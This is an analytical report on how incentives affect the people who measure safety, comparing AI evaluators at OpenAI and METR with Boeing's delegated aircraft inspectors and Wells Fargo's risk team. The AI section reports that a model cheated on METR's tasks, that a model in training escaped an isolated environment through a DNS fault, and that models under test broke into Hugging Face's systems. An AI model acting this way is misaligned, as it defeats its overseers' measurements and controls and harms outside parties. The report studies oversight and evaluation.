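# How pay, promotion and reporting lines affect the staff who measure AI safety

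## Who measures safety at an AI developer, and where their judgment enters

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and record what goes wrong when the models run. The results help them decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what restrictions, and these decisions are worth a great deal of money. A safety measurement is any such result, whether an evaluation score, a ruling that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, or a count of incidents. Outside organisations do some of this work, but much of it stays inside the companies, as Kumari reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

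The people who measure safety at an AI developer work for a company that gains when a model ships. The same company sets their pay, decides whether to promote them and picks their manager. Other industries had similar arrangements before AI. Aircraft makers' own engineers certify aircraft on behalf of the US regulator, risk officers at banks check their colleagues in sales, and stock analysts rate companies that their own banks want as clients. In each industry, people have argued over whether the arrangement biases judgment, and by how much.

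### The two jobs

Evaluators run structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, mostly before a launch (release to customers or wide use inside the company). Incident classification means deciding whether something a model did counts as a safety incident and how severe it was. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published an outline of its procedure for both kinds of work, so readers can trace a result through most of the process.

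For example, the raw results of the cybersecurity tests on Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release in the summer of 2026, are logs of what the model wrote, which tools it called, and whether it got into the target system. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff begin with automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. Staff compile the scores, with any observations that affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can rule that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study by human experts or outside testers. The group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes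 the decision. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The threshold in question for Astra was "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two levels. In cybersecurity, it means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet this threshold in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had already paused some training and research work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, after several evaluations, OpenAI ruled in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold and that its release required stronger safeguards.

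Under the 2025 text of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews every deployment in scope. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company described a safety review before each stage of development and wrote that the group "may" review the outcome.

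At OpenAI, software screens for incidents before a person reviews them. Probes check for patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models check its reasoning and tool use. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a fault in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet from an environment meant to have no access to it. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

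Staff then follow an internal response plan, which OpenAI summarises in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. They decide whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. A response team looks for the cause and the extent of the damage. The company then determines whether it must report the event to the authorities, for instance under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The published summary contains no severity scale and does not identify which role assigns the severity. In the September case, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which draws on the company's own account. Serious incidents can go to the same committees as evaluation results. In July, after OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,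 OpenAI promised to take its completed review to the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee.

### The choices

At several points on these two routes, the rules don't settle what to do, and somebody has to use their judgment. An honest and competent professional could decide either way at each of these points.

- How hard to elicit a capability. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show all it can do, through better prompts, better tools or extra training. OpenAI asks its testers to approximate what a determined adversary could extract, using the highest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best supporting software available. Even so, the company treats any single result as a lower bound. How many more days to spend improving the set-up is a matter of judgment, and stopping early tends to produce a lower score.
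- Which runs to discard. Test environments break and models stumble on bugs. Dropping the spoiled runs sounds neutral, but it can remove most of the evidence on the hardest tasks.
- How to score ambiguous behaviour, such as a correct answer that the model reached by a forbidden route.
- What to compare with the threshold. OpenAI defines its "High" level for biological weapons by the help a model gives to novices, relative to the tools available in 2021, so someone has to estimate how well novices would have done in 2021. The burden of proof matters as much. OpenAI has at times treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. A colleague who asked for positive evidence could read the same scores and rule the other way.
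- When to stop testing. If the automated scores stay below their preset marks, the Safety Advisory Group may close the matter there or order a deeper study. Astra's ruling firmed up only after further evaluations.
- What severity to assign. One grader may see the September event as a model evading its developer's controls, which OpenAI lists under loss of control. Another may see a network fault that engineers had left open and that did little harm. Both descriptions are accurate.

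### How much one choice can matter

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran into the scoring problem in June 2026 when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

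GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard set-up. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task. In one case the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about a secret set of tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR computed the horizon under each way of handling such runs.

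| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Scoring a cheating run as a failure seems right because the model has not done the task. But the model did get the answer, and skill at finding exploits is itself an ability that safety staff worry about, so there is also a case for counting the run as a success. Discarding the runs avoids this choice, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

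After the measurement failed, METR still had to judge the risk. It concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, and based this judgment partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR is an outside evaluator, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR reports that it changed no conclusion as a result of their review, and it published all three figures. Nothing in the episode points to bias, but it is evidence of discretion that a biased evaluator could exploit. Such an evaluator could report 11.3 hours and cite standard practice to make the model look safely below a danger threshold, or find a reason to prefer 270 to advertise the model's power.

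### Pay, promotion and the reporting line

An employer can influence such choices through pay, promotion and the reporting line. Pay includes salary, bonus and often equity, meaning shares or similar rights whose value moves with the company's. Promotion includes performance ratings, rank and access to better work. The reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, rate the results and decide on pay and promotion, so whoever is at the top of it also influences the other two.

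Commercial pressure usually starts outside the company. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argues that every AI company would choose different safety practices if it had no close competitors (Frazier and Adler, 2025).

Reporting lines can also change quickly. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the execution of its framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). By August 2026 the Financial Times was reporting that the company had disbanded the preparedness team and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denies this. It said in a reply printed in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that its research leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all report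 to the head of safety. The dispute is over whether a team still exists, and nobody has shown that a finding changed as a result.

Outside evaluators do not depend on the developer for promotion, but they need its permission to test anything before release. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work as "embedded assessors". One of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee it has not pre-approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI expects to deepen the assessors' access over time.

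Any of the channels can affect a result in three ways. The simplest is deliberate distortion, where an evaluator believes the model is over the threshold but writes that it is not. Another is motivated reasoning, where people weigh evidence in favour of the conclusion that suits them, often without noticing. Experimenters have tested how far money and loyalty produce this effect. An evaluator whose bonus depends on the launch might look harder for flaws in an alarming result than in a reassuring one, and sincerely believe they had treated both the same way.

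Selection can soften a department's findings even if every evaluator reports exactly what they believe and never changes their mind. If managers find lenient evaluators easier to work with, the lenient ones may be promoted while stricter ones leave, and the findings will soften over a few years. Dismissals can have the same effect faster. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, takes the firings as proof that self-policing is dangerous. The stated reason was improper sharing of information with an outside safety partner, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, leaves open whether the firings were justified. If they were, they are weak evidence that evaluators are selected for their findings, though colleagues may still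 have become more careful about what they tell outsiders.

### Three lines of defence

Banks organise risk work into "three lines of defence", a standard design meant to reduce the damage these channels do. The first line is the business itself, the people who lend or trade and who answer for the risks they take. The second is a separate risk or compliance department, which sets limits, makes its own measurements and can object. Such a department is called a control function, meaning that it checks the business and earns no revenue. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two do what they claim and reports its findings to the board. The design works only if the people being checked do not control the pay and careers of those who check them.

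The scheme fits AI developers loosely. An evaluator inside the team that trains a model belongs to the first line, but would belong to the second if they ran the same tests under a risk chief who isn't responsible for a launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does a second-line job, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses whether to reappoint them, and can make decisions without the group. Audit is harder to find. The Preparedness Framework mentions audits only among the information-security controls, and thezvi points out that none of the four embedded assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

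### What would count as evidence

Judgment is biased when it leads to a different result from the one an equally skilled person with no stake in the outcome would have reached from the same record. Because that person's result is hypothetical, evidence of bias has to come from comparison or documents.

The most direct comparison is a back-check, a second measurement of the same thing by someone else. A single disagreement proves little, since METR's own figures span a 24-fold range, but a long series in which the first result mostly favours a launch would be much stronger evidence. Researchers can also look for a change in what staff stand to gain or lose, such as a new bonus scheme or a new manager, and see whether findings shift when the models have not. Documents can settle individual cases, such as a manager's message asking for a different answer, a draft ruling softened without new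 data, or a scoring rule that staff rewrote after seeing the score. To study selection, researchers can compare records of hiring, promotion and dismissal with what each person had found.

The effects of haste are easy to mistake for bias. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks, often through a usage-capped connection shared with other testers. In capability testing, haste mostly causes errors in one direction, because a rushed evaluator draws out less of what the model can do, and the model looks weaker than it is. This error favours the employer even if nobody intended it, so results that lean towards launch are not enough to show bias. Showing bias requires either comparing evaluators who had equally little time but different stakes, or proving that whoever set the deadline knew what it would hide and wanted that. Other honest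 errors should fall in both directions, and staff should correct them as readily when the correction hurts the company as when it helps.

Employees' general fears about their company do not meet this standard. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have told reporters they fear that leaders will put profit before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The fear may be well founded, but it does not show that any particular score or grade changed as a result. Decisions that go against the company's interests need the same care. OpenAI delayed its own work over Astra and then placed the model at its highest danger level, which is evidence against the idea that it always puts the launch ahead of its measurements. But one such decision does not show how the company decided closer cases.

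## Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

Before an airliner can enter service in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design and certify the individual aircraft as safe to operate. The manufacturer's own employees do most of the work behind these approvals, under an arrangement called an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing's ODA has been the subject of employee surveys, fines, government audits and a year-long review that Congress ordered. The records describe how managers pressured these employees and, in a few cases, whether the employees gave in.

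### How an ODA works

The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and other organisations, describes the arrangement. Congress first let the regulator delegate such work in the 1920s, and a 2005 rule change allowed whole organisations with the right expertise to apply for this authority. Boeing has held an ODA since 2009. Its employees who act for the FAA form a unit of over 1,000 members inside the company. Some approve designs or witness tests, some inspect parts and finished aircraft, and others handle the administration. While they perform a delegated task, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. But they are on Boeing's payroll (Stars and Stripes, 2021), and their Boeing supervisors have authority over their pay and careers.

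Of the three main kinds of certificate, a type certificate confirms that a design complies with the regulations, a production certificate that the company can build the design repeatedly, and an airworthiness certificate that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. For a design, Boeing's ordinary engineers prepare the data meant to show that the aircraft meets a rule. A unit member then checks this evidence, sometimes after witnessing a test, and makes a finding on the FAA's behalf about whether the design complies. The approval of the aircraft depends on many such findings. Manufacturers' ODA units routinely handle more than 90% of the work in large aircraft projects, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. The FAA supervises and audits the unit and keeps some decisions for itself. For example, Boeing cannot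 approve the design of a new model such as the 737 MAX 10, as the aviation blog View from the Wing explains in *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*.

A unit member inspects the finished aircraft, lists the faults, checks the repairs and their paperwork, and then issues the certificate. The Anchorage Daily News describes one such inspection, of a 787 built for United Airlines, at Boeing's South Carolina plant on 26 February 2020. Managers had set a 4 p.m. deadline for delivery. An inspector from the ODA unit found several faults, including a dead light at seat 50. Mechanics reported the aircraft ready soon after noon, but the light still didn't work. The plant's director of deliveries texted and called an ODA manager about the deadline, and at least four senior managers came to the scene. A technician from the light's supplier then fitted a new one. The ODA manager found that the technician had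 worked without drawings or instructions, which the inspector needed to see before signing. One of the senior managers became agitated and raised their voice, but the inspectors did not give in. They resolved the matter later that day, and United took the aircraft.

The FAA treated the episode as undue pressure, meaning interference with a finding that a unit member is authorised to make. Although a cabin light matters little to safety, the inspector had to choose between following the rules and allowing a delivery that several powerful colleagues wanted that afternoon. Inspectors can face the same choice over more serious faults.

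### Why the FAA delegates

The main argument for delegation is that the FAA lacks the people to do the work itself. View from the Wing reports that the agency has roughly 400 certification engineers, historically fewer than 100 of them working directly on Boeing, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. This comparison overstates the gap, because most of Boeing's engineers do not certify anything. The 1,000 or so unit members would still outnumber the FAA's Boeing staff by about ten to one, although they also do other work for the company.

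The second argument for delegation is expertise. The engineers who know a new system best usually work for the company that designed it, and an outsider may not know which questions to ask. But this advantage depends on keeping experienced people. The FAA's expert panel heard that experienced unit members were leaving Boeing without being replaced, and that the FAA had a similar problem among the staff who oversee the unit. These losses make delegation less reliable, but they also make it harder for the FAA to take the work back.

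Critics have mostly asked for closer supervision. Senator Cantwell's office (2020) wrote to the Transportation Secretary that the undue pressure and the need for stronger FAA oversight were both well documented.

### Surveys and fines, 2016 to 2022

Boeing surveyed employees about undue pressure in 2016, two years before the first 737 MAX crash. Nearly 40% of the 523 respondents reportedly perceived potential undue pressure. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the MAX has a section on the survey in its chapter on production pressure. The survey can show that employees commonly perceived pressure, but not how often anyone changed a finding because of it.

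The FAA (2020) made much more specific allegations when it proposed two fines, totaling $1.25 million, over the South Carolina plant. In proposing the larger fine, about $1.07 million, it alleged that between November 2017 and July 2019, employees in two ODA units reported to managers who did not hold approved ODA positions. It also alleged that Boeing managers outside the ODA interfered with unit members between September 2018 and May 2019. These managers included the vice president of 787 operations and a senior quality manager, according to Claims Journal (2020). They allegedly pressed an inspector to examine an aircraft that wasn't ready, berated inspectors and threatened to replace them, and waited outside aircraft to time their work. The smaller fine, $184,522, was for the dispute over the cabin light.

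In 2020, the FAA alleged that Boeing had retaliated against a manager in the ODA who filed a report of undue pressure, by declining to interview that manager for a promotion. If proven, this would be a plain example of a career penalty for protecting a measurement. However, the FAA dropped the $33,333 penalty for retaliation in its *Settlement Agreement*, signed in February 2021, after further investigation of "the adequacy of the evidence". The retaliation may still have happened, but it is unproven, and accounts that cite only the 2020 announcement make the allegation look stronger than it is.

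Boeing paid $1,217,854 to settle the two cases. The FAA also collected $5.4 million under a 2015 agreement because Boeing had missed some improvement targets and some of its managers had not given compliance enough priority (FAA, 2021). Boeing called the outcome a fair resolution that took account of its continuing improvements (Insurance Journal, 2021). It had earlier replied that the incidents were properly reported, investigated and disclosed, and that it had taken corrective action. Two Boeing executives wrote to engineering managers that ODA representatives "are the FAA" when they exercise delegated authority.

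The FAA then interviewed Boeing employees itself, between May and July 2021. According to Levin's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, 35% raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. One complained that design engineers "don't listen and keep pushing". BloombergQuint reported that the FAA had spoken to only 32 of about 1,400 people involved in the ODA, so the 35% is 11 people. Even if the 32 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 20% to 52%. The interviews are better evidence of what kinds of pressure occurred than of how common pressure was.

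The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, concluded that weak certification and delegation processes had hindered the agency's oversight of the 737 MAX 8, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The inspector general also concluded that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its members were independent enough.

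Boeing's own later surveys suggest things improved. Integrity Lab, a consultancy founded by a Harvard Business School professor, ran the 2022 survey for the company and worked with the FAA on the questions.

| | 2019 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Boeing | Integrity Lab, for Boeing |
| Employees asked | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Response rate | 60% | 71% |
| Met or perceived interference | 40.1% | 13.9% |
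| Worried about retaliation for reporting it | 37.1% | 24.1% |

Aviation Week cautions against comparing the surveys directly, because they came from different organisations and Boeing published only a summary of the second. People who fear retaliation may also be less willing to answer a survey that their employer commissioned, but non-response alone is unlikely to explain the fall. Even if nobody who ignored the 2019 survey had met interference, the share among everyone asked that year would have been about 24%. For the 2022 share to be as high, about half of the people who did not answer would have to have met interference, compared with 14% of those who answered.

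Fear of retaliation fell less than interference did, and by 2022 more respondents worried about retaliation than had experienced interference. Such fear can deter official complaints, so a drop in complaints does not prove that pressure has eased.

### The reorganisation and the 2024 expert panel

Boeing had already changed the reporting lines in 2021, when it separated the administration of the ODA from its design engineers and business units. The unit is now part of the office of the chief aerospace safety officer. The company also grouped members who do a lot of certification work under supervisors with regulatory experience. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral person whom unit members can ask for advice. A 2020 law requires the FAA to provide advisers to unit members, and Boeing's head of the ODA told Aviation Week that every member now had a named contact at the agency.

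The same law set up the expert panel, which met from March 2023 to February 2024. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven company and union surveys, and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA staff. They worked under non-disclosure agreements that kept proprietary information out of the report. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The method was mostly qualitative, and the report gives examples of pressure without counting them.

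The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that Boeing could still punish a unit member through salary and the rankings it uses for furloughs (periods of temporary leave). Several of the panel's 27 findings explain how Boeing could do this.

Boeing has to audit its engineering unit members every year. According to Finding 20, it let people from outside the ODA take part in these audits, including the member's company supervisor, who also has authority over the member's pay and career path. A supervisor who disliked a member's finding because it delayed a project could mark the member down without ever asking for a different answer. The panel recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider removing people outside the ODA from the audits.

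The panel found a similar weakness in how complaints were handled (finding 4). Managers who decided on evaluations, salaries, promotions and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports from within their own chain of command. The panel learned that this made some employees hesitate to report concerns. Interviewees also doubted that the company's reporting portal was anonymous, and most preferred to tell their manager.

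Under finding 16, the panel wrote that neither the reorganisation nor new training had removed risks such as limited career growth for members whose decisions went against the company. Some members told the panel that their managers had begun to treat them differently or had given them new assignments they hadn't asked for. It is hard to prove that such changes are retaliation, since managers reassign people for many reasons.

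Finding 19 was that much of the new structure had not been put into practice. Some engineering unit members had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The written procedures the panel reviewed still described the previous structure, and none explained how work should flow under the new one. Anyone who looked only at the organisation chart would have thought these members were better protected than they were.

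The panel could not tell how much any of Boeing's measures had achieved, because the company supplied no data on their effects when asked. Under finding 17, the panel concluded that Boeing was not actively monitoring whether the measures worked. The 2022 survey recorded how respondents felt about interference, but it cannot isolate the effect of any one change because Boeing had made several at once.

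Some unit members and other engineers told the panel that independence also made them hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, because a heated argument might look like interference. Yet early advice from a unit member can stop a bad design before it reaches a formal finding. The panel recommended that Boeing clarify that members can mentor colleagues without breaking the rules.

Managers at the regulator could also overrule unit members. Under finding 22, FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both a unit member and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either.

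The panel also looked at executive pay, since executives set the deadlines that others pass down. In 2022, operational performance had a 15% weight in the formula for executives' annual awards, and product safety made up a third of that, or 5 percentage points. Executives received 116% of their target, so product safety accounted for about 4% of the award. They also had some safety incentives outside the formula. The board's safety committee gives advice on individual executives' performance, and since 2020 the board has been able to take back incentive pay from executives who compromise product safety or negligently supervise someone who does. Executives also had to complete safety training in the year they received long-term awards, though this is an easy condition to meet. The panel noted that the formula might have changed for 2023. The 4% figure applies only to executives, and nobody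 has linked it to a particular act of pressure on a unit member.

### The audit of 2024 and the fines of 2025

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (October 2024) found the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories ineffective. The audit focused more on production problems than on pressure on unit members, but an FAA that misses such problems is also less likely to notice when a unit member has been too lenient. According to a second-hand account in View from the Wing, the inspector general also criticized FAA officials for trying in August 2023, without objective criteria, to give Boeing back its authority to issue airworthiness certificates, a decision based on three inspections in the case of the 787.

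The FAA (2025) then proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most were quality-control violations, and the FAA found hundreds of these at Boeing's 737 factory and a subcontractor's factory. But it also found that a Boeing employee outside the ODA had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply. In its announcement, the FAA did not say whether the member signed or how much of the total was for the pressure.

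The incident took place at least two years after Boeing began to separate the ODA from the business, and while the expert panel was at work, which suggests that the reorganisation was not a complete remedy. But one incident does not show that pressure was still common, and it may have come to light because members had become more willing to report.

Boeing paid the full fine in January 2026, but this became public only that September, when Reuters reported it in *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). The FAA had charged the most the law allowed. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led an investigation of the company, had already dismissed the fine as "easily absorbed as the cost of doing business".

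### Pressure and the accidents

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators traced both accidents to flight-control software called MCAS. BloombergQuint reported that Boeing employees had signed off on the software's final design after a change that made it significantly more dangerous. Leaders of the House Transportation Committee wrote in 2020 that issues with the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the program that lets Boeing employees certify aircraft for the regulator, had "played key contributing roles" in the crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Probing Boeing 737 Max Seek Safety Agency's Employee Survey Records* (2020).

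The inspector general put more weight on information. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the FAA and Boeing followed the established certification process, but that limits in that process and in FAA guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. If so, the FAA could have missed the danger even without anyone pressuring a unit member.

Aviation Week gives pressure a larger role. In surveys after the accidents, unit members said they had often felt pushed to approve tests or ignore possible problems, and that those who wanted to speak up saw no clear way to reach anyone sympathetic at the FAA. The magazine concludes that pressure and weak FAA oversight together helped create risks, such as questionable design decisions, that could have been addressed during the MAX's development.

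Both explanations can be partly right, since people who are afraid to raise doubts also leave the regulator less informed. But to show that pressure caused the crashes, an investigator would have to connect a manager's demand to a particular finding about MCAS and show that the unit member would have decided differently without it. None of these accounts makes that connection. The unit members involved may have given in to pressure, misjudged the system, or lacked the facts.

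The pressure in South Carolina is well documented, but no resulting harm has been shown. The FAA concluded in both cases that unit members had done their duty and made sure the aircraft were safe before issuing certificates. The FAA also has not connected the sign-off dispute in the 2025 case with the best-known accident of that period, the January 2024 panel blowout on an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9. It listed the two as separate matters in the same announcement.

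### Certification since 2025

The FAA took back part of Boeing's authority after the crashes. From 2019 its own inspectors issued the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX, and from 2022 they did the same for the 787 because of production problems. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with Boeing's unit members and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that the two groups had comparable findings on production quality over eight months. On 20 July 2026 it returned the task to Boeing for all aircraft of both types.

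This comparison is close to a fair test of bias. Inspectors paid by Boeing and inspectors paid by the government examined aircraft from the same production lines over the same months, so a large difference in leniency should have appeared in the results. The comparison is stronger evidence than a survey of how inspectors felt because it uses what they found.

The comparison was not a true back-check, because the two groups inspected different aircraft. The FAA's announcement includes no counts, so outsiders cannot tell how large a difference would have gone unnoticed. Boeing also knew that its authority depended on the outcome, so its managers had good reason not to interfere with unit members during the trial. The result is therefore better evidence of how unit members perform when the FAA is watching closely than of how they will perform after it reduces its oversight.

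The FAA has promised to continue its inspections and audits and to observe Boeing's safety culture. It renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025, as it had in 2022, when Aviation Week reported that the usual term was five years. The trial covered only the final inspection of finished aircraft. A similar comparison for design findings would require FAA engineers to repeat some of the work that the agency delegates because it has too few engineers.

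## The Wells Fargo risk officer who reported to the executive she oversaw

At Wells Fargo, the team that measured misconduct in the bank's branches worked for the executive who ran them. Unlike Boeing's unit members, who could appeal to rules that the FAA had written, the team set many of its own rules. It decided which complaints to investigate and how extreme an employee's record had to be before anyone looked at it.

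### The sales scandal

The Community Bank was Wells Fargo's largest business, with more than 6,000 branches. Its leaders wanted sales of accounts, credit cards and other products to grow significantly every year, and they set employees goals to match. Under pressure to meet the goals, thousands of employees cheated by opening accounts without asking the customer, moving customers' money between accounts without consent, and entering false phone numbers and email addresses. PwC, a consultancy, later counted about 1.9 million potentially unauthorised accounts from January 2013 to September 2016. That September, two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney announced penalties of $185 million, and the bank dropped its sales goals on 1 October. It later paid $3 billion more to the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

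Most of what outsiders know about the bank's measurements comes from two investigations. Four independent directors ran one for the board, which published the results in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ran the other. Its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (January 2025) contains the findings on Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's group risk officer.

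The directors and the OCC both had a stake in how the failure was explained, since it happened under the directors' own board and the OCC had supervised the bank throughout. The OCC set aside its decision on Russ Anderson when it settled with her in October 2025, so its findings no longer stand as a ruling. The emails, minutes and testimony behind the findings are still evidence, though she disputes much of what the OCC concluded from them.

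### Who reported to whom

Russ Anderson was group risk officer from 2004 to 2016. She had to manage the risk of sales misconduct, and bank policy also required her to offer "credible challenge", which meant arguing against business plans that balanced risk and reward badly. From 2006 she reported to Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, so challenging the sales goals meant challenging her own manager. From January 2012 she also ran the team that reviewed allegations of sales misconduct. In autumn 2013 she began reporting through a secondary "dotted line" to Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, who worked outside the Community Bank.

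In the bank's version of the three lines of defence, Russ Anderson led risk management in the first line and Loughlin's department was the second. Internal audit, the third line, was formally more independent. According to the OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*, filed in January 2020, the chief auditor, David Julian, reported to the board's audit committee and only "administratively" to the chief executive. Paul McLinko, who was responsible for audits of the Community Bank, reported to Julian.

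The directors described Tolstedt and some of her inner circle as insular and defensive, and wrote that even senior leaders in her business were often afraid to disagree. But the reporting line may not explain everything Russ Anderson did. Loughlin testified that the bank's other group risk officers brought him problems sooner than Russ Anderson did. If they also reported to the heads of the businesses they oversaw, the difference must come from her, Tolstedt or the scale of the problem. Loughlin's testimony calls for some caution, because he had paid $1.25 million to settle with the OCC and had a reason to blame others.

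### How a complaint became a case

The oversight team received allegations from the bank's ethics hotline, customers, managers and its own monitoring software. It sent the most serious directly to Corporate Investigations, the department that investigated employees, and sorted the rest by fixed criteria that the OCC describes in detail.

When an employee was accused of opening an unauthorised checking or savings account, the team checked what share of that employee's new accounts lacked a customer's signature. If the share was below 15% and no customers had complained, the team closed the allegation as a non-issue. If it was between 15% and 40%, the team closed the allegation and emailed the employee's managers to recommend training. The team started calling customers only if the share was above 40% or more than 100 accounts were unsigned.

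The calls to customers also limited referrals. The team spoke to at most five randomly chosen customers and generally referred a case only if three of them confirmed the allegation, although one confirmed falsification of records was enough. Suppose a banker had opened three in ten accounts without consent, and all five customers answered and remembered correctly. The chance of three or more confirmations would be about 16%, so this banker would usually have escaped referral.

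In 2014 the team received 10,964 allegations that did not go straight to investigators. It substantiated and referred 693 of them, or 6%, almost the same share as in 2013. With criteria like these, the team could not tell an unfounded complaint from one it had not looked into far enough. The low referral rate does not by itself show that anyone was hiding misconduct, since some of the other allegations were surely mistaken. Complaints also went missing earlier in the process. Accenture, another consultancy, interviewed about 470 randomly selected employees for a 2015 report and warned that branches were not logging all customer complaints.

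### Thresholds that fixed the count in advance

The team also used software to search for offenders. The software mainly looked for "simulated funding", where an employee moved a customer's money into a new account without consent, which made the account look as though the customer wanted it. The first version, in 2013, flagged employees who met fixed thresholds, such as opening at least 50 suspicious accounts in five months. In November 2013, it identified 38 employees for potential simulated funding.

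The bank paused the search that December. When the team resumed it in July 2014, it flagged only employees above the 99.99th percentile for suspicious activity, or one in 10,000, which produced about four names a month. In April 2015 the team lowered the threshold to the 99.95th percentile, or one in 2,000, and the number rose to about 18 a month.

A percentile threshold fixes the number of people flagged before anyone looks at the data, because that number depends on the size of the workforce and the chosen percentile. The software would have flagged about four people a month whether every employee had doubled their simulated funding or halved it, so the number flagged didn't measure how common misconduct was.

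A team with few investigators can reasonably use a percentile to find the most extreme cases and start with those, but managers are mistaken if they treat the resulting cases as a measure of the whole problem. According to a July 2016 presentation, cases from this monitoring had risen 121% in a year. The team had lowered its threshold in April 2015, so part of the rise could have occurred even if employees' behavior hadn't changed.

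The OCC estimated that all versions of the search together caught about 700 employees responsible for some 24,500 accounts, while PwC found about a million accounts with potential simulated funding. By those figures, the search caught about 2% of the accounts, but the comparison is rough. The OCC assumed 35 cases per employee based on monthly data, though some of these employees may have continued for many months, and PwC included every account it could not rule out. Even if the true share were ten times higher, the search would have missed most of the suspicious accounts.

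In its 2020 charges, the OCC alleged that the bank had intentionally designed its controls to catch only the most egregious cases. In its 2025 decision, the OCC found that the controls did not work but declined to settle the remaining arguments about the monitoring. The thresholds kept the count low, but the decision does not establish that anyone chose them for that purpose.

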